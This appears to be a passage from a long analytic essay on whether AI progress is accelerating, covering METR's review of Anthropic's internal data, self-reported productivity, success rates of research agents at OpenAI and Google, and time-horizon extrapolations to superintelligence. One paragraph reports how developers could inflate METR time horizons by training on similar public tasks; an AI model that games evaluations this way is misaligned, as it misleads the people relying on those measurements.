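In late 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a leading advocate of making models bigger, told Reuters that the age of scaling was over and that everyone was looking for the next thing. *Is AI progress slowing down?*, an essay from that period, described a new consensus that making models bigger had stopped working, and called that consensus premature. Pretraining may have been giving smaller returns, but anyone who inferred from this that AI as a whole was slowing was wrong. Reasoning models had already arrived, and the ECI was rising nearly twice as fast as before.

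New methods have kept other technologies improving in the same way. Astral Codex Ten describes the airspeed record as three or four S-curves in a row, with jets replacing propellers and faster kinds of jet replacing slower ones. The record then stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h because nobody would pay to develop the next kind of engine.

Exponential growth also ends if it comes from multiplying S-curves together. Ge and colleagues prove that the product of several equally steep logistic curves with evenly spaced midpoints grows exponentially at first, slows as each curve levels off, and finally stops growing. In that simple case growth can only slow down, which doesn't match the acceleration of 2024. But a method that contributes nothing until someone invents it can raise the growth rate, as reasoning did in their fitted model. The forecast therefore depends on how often such methods are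 invented.

For people who claim no special insight, Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a trend will, on average, continue for about as long as it has already lasted. If we count from 2019, rapid AI progress has lasted seven years, so the chance that it ends within the next two is 22%. But Astral Codex Ten recommends counting from the last time the trend changed shape, and the pace changed in 2024. Counting from April of that year, the chance of another change by late 2028 is 44%. The rule doesn't predict whether progress would then slow down or speed up.

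### Slow effects

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that useful AI products will take decades to spread through the economy, a process they distinguish from inventing AI methods and building the products. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners who only swapped a steam engine for an electric motor gained little. The large gains came after they rearranged whole factories and retrained their workers, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

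METR's chart neither supports nor undermines their argument, because capability could keep doubling every four months even if all of this were true. How businesses use AI would be better evidence. Sales of cloud computing, much of it for AI, are growing fast, and The Business Times reports growth of 48% at Microsoft's Azure. But a company can pay for AI long before it reorganises its work around it.

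Slow adoption by hospitals and factories would not stop AI companies from using their own models for research, where they need nobody's permission and can reorganise the work themselves. But it could still slow that research by reducing revenue. In a post quoted in the discussion thread with Ord, OpenAI describes a cycle in which adoption brings in revenue, which pays for the next round of computing power. If customers take decades to find profitable uses for AI, lenders and shareholders will have to fund that computing power in the meantime, or AI companies will have to make do with less.

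## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

AI companies can use a new model for their own research months before anyone else can, so a research feedback loop should show up there first. Most of the evidence is also inside those companies. In 2026 Anthropic let METR look at some of it.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's researchers did the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

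Zvi quotes METR's longer list of what it saw, which includes the history of Anthropic's gains in algorithmic efficiency, its spending on AI agents, and records of which staff had contributed which advances. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive and had the right to redact anything non-public before METR published.

The benchmark scores covered three models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports their codenames and when they finished training: Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August to September, and Model 4 in September to October. Luisa Rodriguez of the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours says all three are better than any model the public has seen.

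METR estimates from these scores that the AECI, Anthropic's internal index, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, other benchmarks and some models left out. The results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny, though Rodriguez reports that almost all were around 2.

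Taking the interviews and the other data into account as well, METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the METR staff on the project came to believe in the doubling, but not all of them did, according to uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report.

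According to Zvi, the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose effective compute had been growing about tenfold a year, 3.5-fold from training compute and 2.8-fold from better software. If the index rises with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling the index's pace requires effective compute to grow nearly a hundredfold a year. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, so software would have to improve about 27-fold a year instead of 2.8-fold.

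METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. Taken literally, this means that without AI's help Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast. METR calls the figure substantially uncertain. It also thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. This weakens one of the arguments Rodriguez describes for crediting AI, which is that the line steepened just as Claude became able to write code on its own for hours at a time.

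AI mostly contributes by assisting human researchers. One researcher told METR that colleagues had found very promising directions only because they could give Claude ten ideas and see which ones worked. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

METR also looked for anything that might stop further progress within 12 months, such as a shortage of algorithmic ideas, data, or compute for training and experiments. It found no significant bottleneck. This is some evidence against the argument that AI researchers would spend their time waiting for chips. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it has little confidence in its conclusion.

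The AECI could overstate or understate progress. Its tasks have checkable answers, and Anthropic's models are close to the top score on a growing number of them. A rise in the index might therefore exaggerate progress on other work. But METR notes that growth in the AECI has sometimes understated the effect of new models. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where benchmark scores have not risen much faster even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

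### A jump from one large model

Ord has another explanation for the scores, and Rodriguez calls it the strongest objection she has seen. Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. If we allow for such a jump, the trend line is only about 1.4 times as steep as before.

The size of the jump makes this plausible. At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made about 23 months' worth of progress in 12 months. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts the gain from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview at more than eight months' worth in two months, about six more than the old pace would have produced. Without those six, the 12-month total falls to 17 months' worth, or 1.4 times the old pace. Todd estimated the same gain at six months' worth, which would leave a pace of about 1.6 times the old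 one, close to what dprkay found by fitting a jump and a new slope together.

METR's finding that training compute did not grow faster doesn't refute Ord, because a company's compute can grow at a steady average rate even if one training run is far bigger than the last. A better reply is that earlier progress also included big training runs. If one happens every couple of years, the resulting jumps in progress are part of the long-run pace, and removing only the latest one makes recent progress look too slow.

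Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the only part of the analysis that Anthropic had left unredacted. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Ord's 1.4 is within METR's own range of 1.3 to 3, so he and METR disagree more about the size of the acceleration than about whether it exists.

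### Catching up with rivals

Another possibility is that Anthropic was behind and has been catching up. A company that is behind can copy methods its rivals have already shown to work, but it loses this advantage once it catches up.

When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. This matches Ord's figure only by coincidence, because his comes from a different adjustment to the data. If he is right about the jump and Anthropic was also catching up, the true figure could be below 1.4. METR suggests two possible explanations for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. Anthropic's starting point may have been too low, either because the company was behind, as Rodriguez says, or because its early scores understated its models' abilities, as Bot Mutiny says. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case its rivals' inflated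 scores could obscure some of the acceleration.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the result with public data. Rodriguez reports that Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on it and ended up convinced. His check is valuable because it didn't depend on METR's access. But public data leave out Models 2, 3 and 4, so his check can't confirm the most recent part of the curve.

Epoch's own index supports METR less, since in September it was rising no faster than it had been since 2024. If AI is speeding up research at all of the leading companies, the index should start to rise faster as they release models like the ones METR saw.

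### More staff, data or ideas

Anthropic might also have sped up because it put more into its research. METR rules out faster growth in training compute, which leaves staff, data and new ideas as possible causes. According to Rodriguez, METR answers that a hiring spree, a trove of data or a breakthrough could have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* says that the researchers did not agree on the causes and that extra hiring might be one.

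Hiring alone could explain the speedup only if it had been enormous. The calculation above requires software to improve 3.2 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. In the model of research effort from two sections ago, with λ at 0.6, this takes about seven times as much effort, on top of the growth that sustained the old pace. Leading AI companies were already doubling or tripling their staff each year to provide that growth.

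A breakthrough is harder to rule out. A good new idea can make software improve much faster without more effort, and several in a row could sustain that pace for a year. Anthropic's breakdown of its progress into compute, data and algorithms would help settle the question, but Xataka reports that Anthropic redacted it along with other evidence.

### Evidence that outsiders can't check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Xataka, the missing material also included estimates of acceleration in training, forecasts for future models and the analysis of several bottlenecks.

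Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would give away commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risks that worry METR. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

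So the public has to trust METR's judgement more than METR itself considers ideal. Bot Mutiny lists some reasons for caution. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies if it criticises redactions.

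None of this gives METR an obvious reason to exaggerate the acceleration. A more serious problem is that METR says much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure what the evidence showed as a whole. Other experts might interpret it differently, but they can't examine it without the full report, which Zvi wants Congress to demand.

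### Anthropic's own measures

Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. This figure measures how much Anthropic uses Claude to write code, but a company can have AI write nearly all its code and still take almost as long to decide what to build, run experiments and interpret the results.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of its research work that Claude leads under human supervision. That share rose from almost nothing early in 2026 to about a quarter in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If Claude's quarter of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only a third faster. The index leaves out AI's help with work that people lead, which METR was told is the main way AI speeds up research at Anthropic.

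Anthropic estimates the pace of progress directly in the system cards it publishes with new models. Zvi says that the card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and that the card for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. METR then estimated 1.9. These rising figures don't necessarily show that progress accelerated within a few weeks. Infobae reports that, according to METR, its figure is higher than the Haiku card's because it included the unreleased models.

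Small differences between these estimates matter because Anthropic promised to take further security and monitoring measures by the time AI sped up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. It added that the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed 2.

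METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was literally correct, but nobody can measure research speed accurately enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed the threshold. According to Rodriguez, the company based this on the current pace and on what it expects from its next models, and it is still evaluating the implications. The filing is consistent with METR's estimate but doesn't independently confirm it, since both rely on Anthropic's data.

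OpenAI has published a measure that has nothing to do with staff or code. It is the perplexity of its base models, meaning models that have been through pretraining only. If p is the probability that a model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, then

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. He sees a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and an unreleased model.

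This suggests one part of progress has sped up at OpenAI too. But perplexity misses everything that happens after pretraining, including the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. The scores also depend on how each model splits up text and on which text OpenAI uses for testing. OpenAI admits it had little text to test with, and Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement. The graph can't show whether AI caused the improvement.

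### Why self-reported speed-ups mislead

Anthropic's employees give much higher numbers than any of these. In informal Slack polls, those using the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had estimated for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers and because an individual's speed-up is not the same as the whole company's.

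METR found direct evidence in a 2025 controlled trial that programmers can misjudge their own speed. Experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI and others without it. *METR’s developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) reports that they were 19% slower with AI, although they thought it was speeding them up. They had expected a gain of 24%, according to a commenter in a LessWrong thread started by wunan. Another commenter there thought Anthropic's staff are probably biased towards overrating their own models.

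The trial used the tools of early 2025, so its result is weak evidence of how useful AI is now. METR began a new experiment to measure this, but developers had come to rely on AI so heavily that some refused to work without it. Those developers are probably the ones AI helps most, so an experiment without them would understate the benefit. Bowley points out that METR considered the data too compromised to give a reliable result, though some posts have cited an 18% gain from the experiment.

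METR had no usable trial, so it surveyed technical workers instead. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times (METR, 2026). The gap makes sense if people spend the time they save on tasks they hadn't previously thought worth doing.

The respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026. The 2025 figure looks high next to a trial from about the same time in which AI slowed people down, though the trial tested a different group on different work. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR suspects this is because they knew about the earlier gap between how much people believed AI helped them and its measured effect.

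Even an accurate figure for how much AI speeds up individual researchers would not equal the speedup in research overall. Suppose AI makes a researcher 12 times as fast at half of the job and doesn't help with the other half. The whole job then takes 54% as long as before, so the researcher is 1.8 times as productive. Research progress rises by less than that if researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for experiments. Some of Anthropic's staff could well be right about a twelvefold gain on particular tasks, therefore, even if the company's progress has only doubled.

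Thomas Kwa (2026), the first author of METR's time horizon paper, tried to avoid relying on self-reports by estimating the speedup from the amount of code produced. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculates that if each line is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. He got this result with every standard economic model he tried.

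In one common model, output is

output = code^(1/2) × other work^(1/2)

Eight times as much code with the same amount of other work raises output by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. But if each project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, eight times as much code would be useless without eight times as much other work. A researcher who used to spend half the day coding could at most double both, even if AI wrote all the code and left the whole day for other work. Researchers working efficiently under those conditions would not produce eight times as much code, so the eightfold increase is evidence that extra code can replace some other work.

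That inference depends on the code being worth writing. A reader discussing Kwa's estimate describes testing more product ideas because AI makes testing easy, but finding good ones about as often as before. AI may also write longer code than people do for the same purpose. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with him and that only Claude had checked his mathematics. His estimate still suggests that the gain to individual researchers is probably more than trivial, but we can't tell from the amount of code how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research as a whole.

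### A steeper line or a curve that keeps bending

Doubling the pace doesn't by itself make growth faster than exponential. Suppose the index had been rising by 15 points a year. The table shows what happens if the pace stays the same, doubles once, or doubles at the start of every year. The last row uses the rough rule that 5 points correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon.

| | Same pace | Pace doubles once | Pace doubles every year |
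|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain after 1 year | 15 points | 30 points | 30 points |
| Total gain after 2 years | 30 points | 60 points | 90 points |
| Total gain after 3 years | 45 points | 90 points | 210 points |
| Doubling time of the horizon in year 3 | 4 months | 2 months | About 2 weeks |

In the middle column, the time horizon grows exponentially with a new, shorter doubling time. In the last column, the doubling time keeps shrinking, so growth is faster than exponential. The two columns show the same time horizon at the one-year mark, and METR had only one year of data after October 2025.

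Rodriguez describes how acceleration could continue. Anthropic would make two years of progress in one year, another two years' worth in the next six months, then the same amount in three months, and then in six weeks. This is hyperbolic growth. The periods can never add up to more than 24 months, so the pattern has to break down within that time.

Even if AI caused the acceleration, the acceleration might not continue. A better coding assistant could double the pace of research once without making it keep rising. For the pace to keep rising, each new model has to speed up research by more than enough to offset ideas getting harder to find. METR saw some signs that this might be happening. According to the translation on uncutnews, METR says it might be underestimating the acceleration, partly because some growth rates had recently increased further. The Indian Express reports that AI's contribution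 had been growing over time.

The AECI could provide a clearer test over the next year or two. If the line stays at its new slope, a one-time speedup will be enough to explain it. If it steepens again while training compute stays on its old trend, and other companies' models show the same change, the case for a feedback loop will be much stronger.

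## Whether benchmark gains carry over to real work

The tests behind the AECI, the ECI and METR's time horizon mostly have answers that a program can check. If AI improves more slowly at the work people need done than at these tests, extending the curves gives too early a date for superintelligence. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published figures on how often AI agents succeed at tasks from the companies' own researchers.

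### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provided the first figures in September. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long they would probably take a person. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

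OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates how often agents complete research tasks on their own. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on two- to four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% on four- to eight-hour tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's caveat that some of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over.

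Success also varies with the kind of work. The table adds figures from the same update, as reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
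| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models | 25% |

Code that runs finished models has the lowest of these rates, even though it's easy to check whether it works, and communication is near the top. So the rates don't fit a simple rule that AI does best where results are easy to check. But the tasks may differ in length, and a classifier can probably spot broken code more easily than a poor message.

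Google's safety report for its newest model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end, but found that AI was automating some parts of the research while humans remained involved.

### A 33-fold gap

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses the two companies' data to estimate 80% time horizons for real research tasks. He gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He then compares these with the horizons predicted from the models' ECI scores, assuming that every 5 points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. The predicted horizons are roughly 9 hours for OpenAI, 33 times his estimate, and roughly 6 hours for Google, 41 times his estimate.

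Naam's 16 minutes is higher than OpenAI's own figure because he allowed for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the tools that agents use. Such problems can greatly shorten the 80% horizon. If 15% of tasks fail no matter how good the model is, the model must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With β at 1 in METR's formula, that cuts the 80% horizon to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. If 20% of tasks were bound to fail, the 80% horizon would be zero. Naam says that the uncertainty in his adjustments doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

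As a rough check, the next table shows METR's formula fitted to OpenAI's published success rates. The fit assumes typical lengths of 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours for the two groups of tasks.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The October estimate happens to equal Naam's, although his includes an upward adjustment and this one doesn't. The match supports only the rough size of the estimate, because the 80% row extends the fit to tasks far shorter than those in the data. Because the published percentages are rounded, the true change at 80% could be anything from no growth to a doubling. The 50% row is more reliable, and its doubling time for real tasks is only slightly longer than the four months found on benchmarks. The evidence for a widening gap therefore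 depends heavily on the chosen success rate.

Much of the gap may come from how the two sides measure human time. Kwa and colleagues timed people who had relevant expertise but were generally new to the particular task. Someone new to a piece of software has to find the right files, work out how they fit together and learn which fixes have already failed, while a maintainer knows all this and may only need to change one line. OpenAI's estimates presumably refer to researchers who know their own projects.

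Naam accepts that this could make up to a tenfold difference. A job that takes the expert 16 minutes would then count as 2 hours 40 minutes on METR's scale, and the gaps would shrink from 33-fold and 41-fold to about 3-fold and 4-fold. METR found that outside contractors took up to 18 times as long as its own maintainers, and at that ratio the gap at OpenAI would be less than twofold.

A gap that stays the same size only delays the curve. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. If a tenfold difference in human time accounts for part of the gap, the remaining factor of 3.3 delays the curve by about seven months.

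A widening gap would slow the curve's growth as well as delay it. Naam argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts, and more slowly than in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The following table shows how long an 80% horizon would take to reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. The eight-month doubling time is only an illustration.

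| | 80% horizon now | Doubling time | Time to reach 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark-based estimate | 9 hours | 4 months | 17 months |
| Real work, constant gap | 16 minutes | 4 months | 37 months |
| Real work, widening gap | 16 minutes | 8 months | 74 months |

Growth in the last row is still exponential, but the gap between benchmark and real work doubles every eight months, so a forecaster can't correct for it by adding a fixed delay.

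Naam's evidence of a widening gap covers about four months, in which the benchmark trend predicts a single doubling. Over so short a time, a change in the tasks researchers delegate could create or hide this effect. OpenAI said in September that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level work more often. If the tasks also became harder than earlier tasks of the same length, the success rate would understate how much the agents had improved. Google's data cover only one period, so they can't show whether the gap is widening.

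Developers could also widen the gap by training for the tests. *How to game the METR plot* points out that descriptions of many of METR's tasks are public and that some come from cybersecurity contests, so a company could lengthen its model's horizon by training on similar contests. Citing Bloomberg, iDNES.cz's *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky* reports that some Google employees doubted whether Gemini 4 Argon's test scores matched what it could do, especially in programming, while others thought Google had caught up with its rivals.

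### Work that needs judgement

Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that call for judgement in METR's November 2026 update. In one task, models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff to mark. The staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. By contrast, Faisal (2026), relaying a report in The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, as measured by METR's time horizon.

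The models are getting better at designing tests, though. METR now rates the work of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier it rated models' work "clearly below the bar". These ratings have no unit, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from them. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

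AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how Peter Kirgis and colleagues, a team based at Princeton, tested agents on whole research projects. The team asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions, then gave agents the questions, thousands of dollars' worth of credits and computing power, and six days. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have seen the answers in training or looked them up. The original researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

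The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them after trying them on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course after that. When their own AI reviewers found faults, many of which the experts later raised too, the agents mostly added caveats to their existing findings. Both runs ended with more than half of the API budget unspent.

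Two projects are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach. Some of the failures look fairly easy to fix. An agent that ignores a page limit or leaves its budget unspent may need better instructions or software around it, but it is less obvious how to stop an agent from abandoning a good idea after a bad test. Witkin notes that few of the tasks behind METR's own chart require careful use of a limited resource, so the chart would probably not have shown the budget problem.

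Agents can struggle with research even when grading is easy. METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a language model as fast as possible, scored by training time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes what METR was measuring as an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the same money buys the same improvement from AI as from people. AI is cheaper than people below that budget and more expensive above it.

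Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. METR estimated that a 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, worth about $2,500. The models started from a highly optimised record from March 2026 and could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, and the expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The cost of human work is very uncertain, and newer models might do much better. But even with a perfect grading system, these models were evidently not good at finding improvements once people had found the obvious ones.

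Agents do much better when they have an existing program to copy. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software but can't judge if the science is right* covers eight projects, mostly in biology. In one, a rewrite that combined 15 separate tools cut the running time on a large dataset from more than 15 hours to 15 minutes. Another team found that a rebuilt program's results matched the original's more than 99.8% of the time on 10,000 DNA or RNA fragments. But the agents couldn't reliably judge whether their work was scientifically correct, and people spent less time writing code and more time checking it.

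### Activity and output

Researchers at OpenAI clearly find agents useful despite the failures. In October, the median researcher's agents used $2,400 worth of computing a day at list prices. Agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days for each researcher every day, 11 times as much as in May. In a survey of 101 employees, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's staff for three months to keep the best coding agents. (They weren't actually offered the trade.)

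A model can be worth using even if it succeeds less than 80% of the time. If a researcher can see within minutes that an attempt has failed, an agent that succeeds half the time on three-hour jobs may save a lot of work. But when mistakes are hard to spot, as OpenAI's staff say they sometimes are, checking can use up much of the time saved.

The surge in agent use appears to have affected OpenAI's output much less than its activity. By the company's own version of the ECI, its best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year for the whole field since late 2024. The difference is only about 17%, but most of the roughly twelve months OpenAI measured came before the surge, and research can't improve models that have already been released. OpenAI also ran more experiments per researcher in August than in any month since January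 2025, but it had more computing power too.

The most important ideas still came mainly from people. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra in November, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said Codex had identified key insights, and another said his own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models. These are a few people's recollections, but they suggest that AI was starting to do more than carry out instructions.

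### Whether judgement can catch up

People who expect benchmark gains to carry over can accept that judgement lags. They argue that hard-to-grade skills may improve later, as models learn from longer projects and better feedback. Results in mathematics give this view some support. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, notes that AI helped settle a problem that had been open for 87 years. OpenAI claims that an internal model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*. Zvi, in *AI #196*, reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859.

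If these results hold up, they are far more impressive than a high score on a maths exam. Finding a long proof involves choosing between many possible approaches, most of which fail, so it must require something like judgement. The results would also mean that benchmark scores understate AI's progress in mathematics, which is the opposite of Naam's gap.

But a computer can check a proof if someone writes it in a formal language such as Lean. Anthropic used Claude to cut the Riemann proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. Lean can verify a proof however clumsy it is. AI researchers have no equivalent way to check which of ten ideas deserves an expensive training run. Mathematics is therefore good evidence that AI can do very hard and original work when it can test its attempts easily, but weaker evidence that it will soon choose research directions well. The improvement in METR's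 ratings of test designs is more direct evidence on that point, though a much smaller achievement.

AI companies could answer much of this by testing successive models on the same real tasks. A company would draw the tasks at random from everything its researchers do, including work they wouldn't normally give to an agent, and measure how long they take people who know the projects. An 80% horizon of 16 minutes would grow to about two hours in a year if it doubled every four months, but only to 45 minutes if it doubled every eight. An outside group would need to keep some tasks secret so that developers couldn't train for them.

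To test judgement, researchers could repeat the Princeton team's experiment on dozens of unpublished questions with each new generation of models. They could also give people six days to work on the same questions, then have reviewers assess all the papers without knowing which were written by agents. If the agents' papers began to do as well as the human ones, that would be much stronger evidence that agents were getting better at research than another doubling of the time horizon.

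## From a growth curve to a date for superintelligence

To get a date from an exponential curve, a forecaster needs the present level, the level that counts as arrival, and the doubling time. If the time horizon is h₀ today and doubles every d months, it will be h₀ × 2^(t/d) after t months. Setting this equal to a threshold H and solving for t gives

t = d × log₂(H / h₀)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to come, and d is how long each one takes.

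In March 2026, METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and put its 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more. A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, which is 125 times 16 hours, or about seven doublings. If the horizon doubles every 4 months, close to the recent pace, it would reach a year of work in 28 months, in July 2028. It would take 25 months if it doubles every 3.6 months, and 49 months, until April 2030, if it doubles every 7 months, which was METR's original estimate.

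The one rough check since then is GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, which reportedly had a horizon of about a working week. A 16-hour horizon in March would grow to 45 hours by September if it doubled every 4 months, and to 29 hours if it doubled every 7 months. The faster pace fits better, but 16 hours was only a lower bound, and a higher starting point would mean slower growth.

Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, made a similar extrapolation for policymakers in early 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon, at 12 hours. He wrote that if the trend held, models would be able to finish a task that takes a week in 2028, one that takes a month in 2029 and one that takes a year in 2031. Those dates fit a seven-month doubling time if a year is counted as 8,760 calendar hours. If it is counted as 2,000 working hours, the same method gives mid-2030 for year-long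 tasks, more than a year earlier.

Fox advises policymakers to watch the slope of the curve more than the current point on it, since it hardly matters whether the true horizon is 12 hours or 16. He is right about errors of that size, because the difference is only 0.4 doublings, or less than two months at a 4-month doubling time. But a tenfold error in the starting point or the threshold equals 3.3 doublings, which moves the date by 13 months at a 4-month doubling time and by 23 months at a 7-month one. Errors that large are possible, given how much longer METR's outside contractors took than its own maintainers to make the same fixes.

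An error in the doubling time matters more the further away the threshold is, because it recurs with every doubling. If the true doubling time is half a month longer than the forecaster thinks, the forecast date will be 3.5 months too early if the threshold is seven doublings away and 6 months too early if it is twelve.

The doubling time also depends on which measure a forecaster chooses. *Think Fast* (2026) estimated horizons for models that had to answer without first writing out their reasoning. With some longer agentic tasks included, these horizons doubled every 319 days, with an uncertainty range of 155 to 612 days. Seven doublings would then take about 6 years, with a range of 3 to 12. METR's figures are a better guide to what people can do with current models, because those models do write out their reasoning.

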